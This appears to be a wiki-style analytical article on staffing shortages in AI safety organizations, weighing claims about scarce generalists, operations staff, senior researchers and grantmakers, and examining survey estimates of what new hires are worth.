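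How much this matters depends on how long the training takes. Several of the 2026 interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One organization hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organization's efficiency.

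The former head of a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted the estimate. Without extensive individual mentoring, which few organizations provide, a newcomer might learn to summarize the main views about AI risk in a few bullet points and mistake this for understanding them. An organization could hire an outsider as an accountant and keep them in that role, but it would have to limit the promotion of anyone who did not understand strategy.

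Zurek, who had organized an EA community before moving into AI safety, got a place on a six-month full-time fellowship and could not imagine becoming a field-builder from outside without something similar. The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation announced in their April post, lasts three months, and the first few weeks are for developing project ideas and learning about the field. Its design implies that at least some carefully selected junior people can learn enough in months.

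People disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. A few weeks seems plausible for an operations manager to learn the main organizations, funders and terms. It seems less plausible for a chief of staff to learn enough in that time to decide which donors to approach while the chief executive is away. Even then, an employer that searches for a year for someone who already has the context could have spent that year teaching it to a good manager.

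### Whether employers create the shortage

Rejected applicants have made a similar argument. In February 2026, Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why strong candidates could not find work if the problems were so urgent. Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, answered that people with great credentials often lacked the context or specific skills a job required. Organizations also struggled to manage and integrate more staff, so a field could need more people than its employers could take on.

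Nick objected that an employer with 300 good applicants can be picky and naturally chooses the one who needs the least supervision. By contrast, technology companies that urgently needed staff during the COVID-19 pandemic hired people who were not a perfect fit and trained them. Nick also asked why funders were not spending more on middle managers and training if management capacity was the real limit.

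Nick's reply reveals a circular problem. Organizations say they cannot take on more people because they lack managers, but the managers they want are scarce because these employers insist on people who need little training. Training is hardest when an organization has the fewest people to do it, so a small employer may be sensible to avoid it even if the field would benefit from more of it.

Other applicants complained about how employers judged experience from elsewhere. Alex Parry, replying to Nick, argued from conversations with mid-career professionals that employers could value a couple of years in EA jobs above much longer experience with greater responsibility outside EA. Someone with more than 20 years in public health, commenting on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. Another applicant, who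 had spent over 12 years building organizations, described being repeatedly rejected at the CV stage for having no AI safety background.

Some outsiders get past the filter. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in AI systems, hired its people and operations manager from outside the AI safety community. The manager had previously worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's civil service.

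Employers may also be looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. Commenters pointed to the environmental, labor and civil rights movements, which have employed organizers for decades. Zurek agreed that these people existed but said that there was no obvious place to find them as a group and that their job titles made them hard to search for. Jamie Harris, who runs a career bootcamp at CEA, was surprised to read that senior people were scarce, because the bootcamp attracted relatively many experienced professionals, many of them interested in AI safety. Harris asked for introductions to employers who could not find such people.

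Almost nobody knows how the rejected people would have performed, so it is hard to tell whether employers are wrong to insist on context. Good Structures reports that organizations rarely check how rejected candidates did later, or whether scores in past hiring rounds predicted performance. Rowe himself was not convinced that employers should rely heavily on signs of context.

### Who gains from the claims

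Many of the people who describe the shortage also offer a remedy for it, and they tend to see the shortage where their remedy would help. 80,000 Hours stresses the need for senior staff and invites experienced professionals to use its free career advice. Rowe stressed the need for recruiters while looking for recruiters. Gen Stream, a one-week program in London for people starting out, tells prospective applicants that the gap is widest at the entry level. The two people who conducted the 2026 interviews were trying to enter the field themselves and began with the idea of creating a fellowship for generalists. Rejected applicants benefit if employers relax their requirements. They may all be right about the part of the field they know, but their interests are a reason to prefer hiring records to general impressions.

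Kairos has the most at stake. It published its case for a generalist gap alongside an invitation to apply to the Generator Residency, and later raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programs. It is also an employer with the problem it describes. Its job advertisement *Head of Groups* (2026) lists firsthand experience with university AI safety groups or similar work, knowledge of the field, good judgment about people and deep concern about AI risk as requirements. Kairos offered up to $270,000 a year in the San Francisco Bay Area and $5,000 for a successful referral. If it struggles to fill this job, low pay is unlikely to be the reason, but the list of requirements could be.

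The residency, which brought 27 people to Berkeley in the summer of 2026, is a more useful test of whether training can ease the shortage. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects, which included a management course for AI safety staff, a shared directory of candidates and workshops for mid-career professionals. Two residents worked as chiefs of staff, a job 80,000 Hours had listed among the hardest to fill. One spent the largest share of their time recruiting for a new organization, and the other handled emails and helped search for a chief executive.

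These placements suggest that some leaders will accept a less experienced chief of staff when a program selects and supports the person. But they were summer projects, and a leader takes a smaller risk on a resident than on a permanent employee. Kairos calls the first cohort successful but doesn't say how many residents found jobs. Its stated goal was to place most of those looking for work in full-time jobs by August 2027, 12 months after the program's end.

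## How much does an operations hire add?

The harm from a shortage of operations staff depends on how much one more hire would add. In its guide to operations management, 80,000 Hours called operations staff "multipliers" because they make everyone else in an organization more productive.

### How operations staff help other people

In the simplest version of the argument, Singh said that donors already covered Bostrom's salary, so more donations could not buy more of his research, but a good assistant could free up time for it. She told Wiblin and Harris that she had once estimated the saving at about an hour of his time a day, half of which he would otherwise have spent making decisions. She called those numbers "handwavy" and thought that Bostrom, who was already efficient, might have found a way to fit the tasks in anyway. Across FHI, she thought she could free up more than eight hours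 of researchers' time a day by supporting 10 to 12 people. That is roughly 40 to 48 minutes each, which is plausible for people who would otherwise do their own recruiting and paperwork.

80,000 Hours also wrote that MIRI's researchers spent more than 95% of their working time on research, and credited the operations team. It did not explain how this was measured or what the percentage would have been without the team. If it would have been 60%, the team increased research time by more than half, but if it would have been 90%, the increase was small.

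Operations staff also let an organization grow. Wiblin, who had run CEA, said that without them an organization either cannot hire or quickly becomes a mess. Singh said that a researcher who wants an intern but has no operations support either finds one alone, repeating other people's mistakes, or drops the project.

Operations staff can also prevent disasters. Wiblin knew of a case in which they noticed someone embezzling money and stopped it before the organization collapsed. Preventing one such disaster could be worth more than years of saved time. But as Singh pointed out, nobody knows which disasters a well-run organization has avoided, or whether it has avoided any.

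If Mac Aulay is right, the benefit of an operations hire can't be measured only by the time saved. If operations staff only saved time, an organization would need a fixed ratio of them to researchers. She told Wiblin and Harris that good operations staff solve problems researchers could not, and that they can make a project safe enough to attempt by working out in advance how it might fail. Her main example was EA Global, CEA's conference, which took hundreds of hours of skilled operations work.

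Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI made a similar point about a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico. He thought it had started much of the later work on AI safety and strategy, and was probably more important than any single recent piece of research. If so, hours saved are a poor measure of what the organizers achieved. But the organizers should not get all the credit, since the conference also depended on the people who came.

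### What leaders said their hires were worth

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of EA organizations how much money would make up for a typical recent hire not having been available, to them or anyone else, for three years. It asked a similar question in 2018, and a 2024 survey included two narrower ones.

| What the respondents valued | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: recent hire, three years (median) | $250,000 | $1.0 million |
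| 2017: recent hire, three years (mean) | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 2018: recent hire, three years (median) | $450,000 | $3.0 million |
| 2024: first choice instead of runner-up (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024: hire instead of an empty post (mean) | $272,222 | $1.45 million |

A few very high answers raised the 2017 means far above the medians. Without one outlier, the mean for a senior hire falls from $7.6 million to $3.6 million.

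These figures all combine operations with research, management and outreach. In 2018, though, 80,000 Hours did list director of operations among the typical senior roles, and events organizer and administrator among the junior ones.

80,000 Hours therefore asked two managers specifically about operations staff. Kyle Scott of BERI valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. Snyder-Beattie said his figures for an excellent hire would be towards the high end of the survey results. He added that a typical project manager at FHI raised about $1 million a year in grants from research councils and trusts.

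The grant figure is the most concrete of these, but it overstates what the project manager added. The funders were also paying for the researchers' ideas and reputation, and a different project manager would have raised some of the money. Both men managed operations staff, so they were valuing their own teams.

The 2024 figures come from Rethink Priorities, which surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of EA community-building organizations. They are lower partly because the earlier surveys asked a different question, about losing an existing employee for three years, during which the person could not work for anyone else. The 2024 figures are means, and the median value placed on hiring the first choice over the runner-up was only $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior one.

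Rethink Priorities also says the earlier figures did not adjust for the employer's ability to find a replacement, but 80,000 Hours says they did. The 2017 question did not mention replacements, so some respondents may have considered them and others not. The 2024 comparison with the runner-up is more useful for someone deciding whether to accept a job, as long as there is a runner-up the employer would hire.

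### Why the prices are unreliable

These sums were hypothetical, and 80,000 Hours thought that most respondents had spent only a couple of minutes on the question. In 2017, many people answered one of the trickier survey questions in reverse. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (May 2019) reviewed explanations for the high figures. Leaders might overrate their own staff, or picture the loss of an employee more vividly than the uses of the money. An organization that could easily raise funds might also name a huge sum because extra money was of little use to it, in which case the answer mostly reflects how little it valued donations.

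High values are possible, though. 80,000 Hours pointed out that GiveWell, with about 25 employees, directed around $100 million a year to charities. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few percent could be worth millions of dollars over three years. But 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated the survey figures and advised people not to rely on them when choosing a career.

The question also asked about a recent hire, while most readers need to know the value of the next applicant. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) explained that a recent hire has already got through selection and some training and has earned some trust, whereas the next applicant has not and might not work out. The person who wrote the question later said the framing was probably a mistake.

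In the comments, a critic named Alex argued that applicants should also subtract what senior staff could have achieved with the time they spend on a new hire. A defender of the figures agreed about the time spent on hiring and estimated that it would lower the value of a junior hire by about 14%. But he thought leaders had already included the time spent managing the hire in their figures. Alex doubted this because, in his experience, leaders lowered their figures or added caveats when he pressed them.

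80,000 Hours asked the 2017 respondents who felt most constrained by a lack of talent why organizations didn't offer higher salaries if good staff were worth so much. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and, because existing staff would need raises too, total costs by about 30%. For an organization that spends $2 million a year and makes five hires, that would mean spending $600,000 more a year for half an extra hire. The respondent also expected existing staff to become slightly more productive and more likely to stay, which would recover some of the cost.

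Other respondents worried about resentment among existing staff or thought money would not help. One wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist". Another thought the problem was learning to trust and train people who could eventually do the work.

Fixed university pay scales are a good explanation for low operations salaries at FHI and CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that a skilled person willing to accept such a salary "brings a huge amount of return". Independent nonprofits had more freedom to set salaries. Fairness to existing staff is a weak reason not to raise one person's salary if that person is really worth millions. 80,000 Hours thought operations staff should probably earn more than similarly skilled people in other roles.

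Its explanation for slow hiring is more convincing. Each organization had fewer than 30 staff and could train only a few new people at a time. One bad hire could undo the work of several good ones. An organization might therefore value its last hire highly and still turn away good applicants.

The cost of managing people also makes small differences between candidates more important. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, each hire uses $100,000 of a manager's time a year. A candidate who produces $150,000 of value adds a net $50,000, while one who produces $110,000 adds a net $10,000. The first candidate is worth five times as much to the employer despite producing only 36% more.

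### What happens if the applicant says no

In an example with invented numbers, an organization has ten researchers, and an operations hire would save each of them 8% of their time. That adds up to 0.8 of a full-time researcher.

Suppose that if the applicant declines, the organization hires a runner-up who is 90% as good and saves 0.72 of a researcher's time instead of 0.8. By accepting, the applicant adds only the difference of 0.08, or about four weeks of one researcher's time a year.

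Now suppose there is no acceptable runner-up, and the post would stay empty for six months until the organization found someone equally good. The applicant then adds half a year of the full benefit, or 0.4 of a researcher-year, which is five times the first-year gain in the case with a runner-up. The difference shrinks if people stay, because an applicant who is better than the runner-up keeps adding 0.08 each year.

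What happens when a candidate turns down a job depends partly on how the employer hires. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring* distinguishes employers that decide in advance how many people they want from those that hire everyone above a certain standard. The first kind offers the job to the next-best candidate. The second kind usually ends up with one person fewer, because it was already going to hire everyone else it considered good enough.

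The value of accepting the job also depends on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose the runner-up goes to another AI safety organization and adds 0.3 of a researcher there, after allowing for anyone they displace. The applicant's decision to accept then adds 0.38 of a researcher in total. 80,000 Hours called this a "spillover benefit" and argued that its survey might undercount the value of hires by leaving it out.

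But the applicant also gives up other work. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* argues that the benefit of hiring people who would do good anyway is only the difference between the good they do in the job and the good they would do elsewhere. If the applicant could also have added 0.3 at another organization, that loss cancels the spillover and the total is 0.08 again. If the runner-up instead leaves the field after too many rejections, there is no spillover to offset the loss, and the total is negative.

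Saved time alone doesn't always justify an operations hire. An eleventh researcher who lost 8% of their time to the same chores would add 0.92 of a researcher, compared with 0.8 for the operations hire. If the two cost the same and were equally easy to find, the researcher would be the better choice. With 12 researchers, the operations hire would add 0.96 of a researcher and be the better choice, even before counting growth or prevented disasters. This fits 80,000 Hours' argument that operations becomes more important as organizations grow.

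### Generalists, senior researchers or grantmakers

By 2026, people who hired or trained staff for AI safety disagreed about which kind of person the field lacked most. Kairos and Constellation called generalists "the binding constraint". They estimated that the field had a few hundred generalists and a few thousand researchers. They also thought that additional researchers were adding less than before, especially those outside the top 10%. But they deliberately did not make a strong claim that generalists have more impact than researchers.

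MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, reached a different conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organizations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so employers choose people who need little supervision. The interviews were mainly about technical research, and MATS reported overall impressions without counting answers. MATS also found growing demand for "Amplifiers", who support research and manage projects across organizations. Kairos and Constellation would class many of them as generalists.

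In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), a hiring manager at Coefficient Giving, wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When a strong candidate declined an offer, Coefficient Giving often hired nobody instead and usually held the money for another year.

A grantmaker who directs $30 million adds less than $30 million of value, because the money would still exist without them. If it would otherwise have been spent a year later, they add the benefit of spending it sooner. The median leader in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey discounted donations by 16% a year, which puts that benefit at about $4 million. 80,000 Hours had very little confidence in its discount rates, and the benefit would be larger if the most important years for AI safety are close.

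Several commenters doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. According to a rejection email one of them posted, more than 1,500 people had applied. Another asked why Coefficient Giving did not hire the runner-up. lukeprog replied that it sometimes did, but that it kept a high standard partly because managers had little time.

Scott Alexander, who had sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for another fund, named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. If good grants were that easy to find, a shortage of grantmakers would be hard to explain. The reply was that such organizations might want more varied funders, not meet Coefficient Giving's standard for more funding, or be waiting for someone to review them. Most of the new staff time would also go into identifying missing projects and recruiting founders for them, which takes much longer than reviewing applications.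 Aaron Scher said the key question was whether that approach would work, and he had seen no evidence that settled it.

The three claims conflict less than they seem to, because they may all be describing a lack of experienced people who can direct other people's work. Kairos and Constellation include grantmakers and managers among their generalists, while MATS and lukeprog describe senior people with too little time to manage new staff. Operations staff can relieve that shortage indirectly by taking work off these senior people. In the invented example, 0.8 of a researcher is worth much more if the time belongs to people who could use it to supervise juniors.

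Scarcity affects how much a hire adds, but the scarcest people are not necessarily the most valuable, because a rare skill can add very little. Suppose a researcher is worth $2 million to an organization and a chief of staff $1 million, but ten equally good people want the research job and nobody suitable wants the other. An eleventh applicant for the research job adds almost nothing, while a suitable chief of staff adds the full $1 million. Someone who could do either job equally well should become the chief of staff, even though the research job is worth more. That advantage disappears once a few more suitable people apply to be chief of staff.

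The surveys can't be used to settle which job is worth more, because their questions measured different things. In 2018 the median value of adding someone who could do technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI was $2.5 million, based on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy should pay to bring a new person into the community. The median for keeping a senior hire of any kind was $3 million, based on what an organization would need in exchange for losing an existing employee for three years.

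AI could change the comparison. Kairos and Constellation thought it plausible that AI would automate safety research sooner than most other work, which would favor people who can organize projects and manage others. MATS reported that organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people with good research and strategic judgment who could work well with others and direct AI systems. These forecasts favor experienced people generally, including senior researchers.

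Neither group estimated how much operations work AI might also take over. If AI did most of the email, travel booking and application tracking, an operations hire would save less time, and the case for hiring one would depend more on Mac Aulay's argument about new projects.
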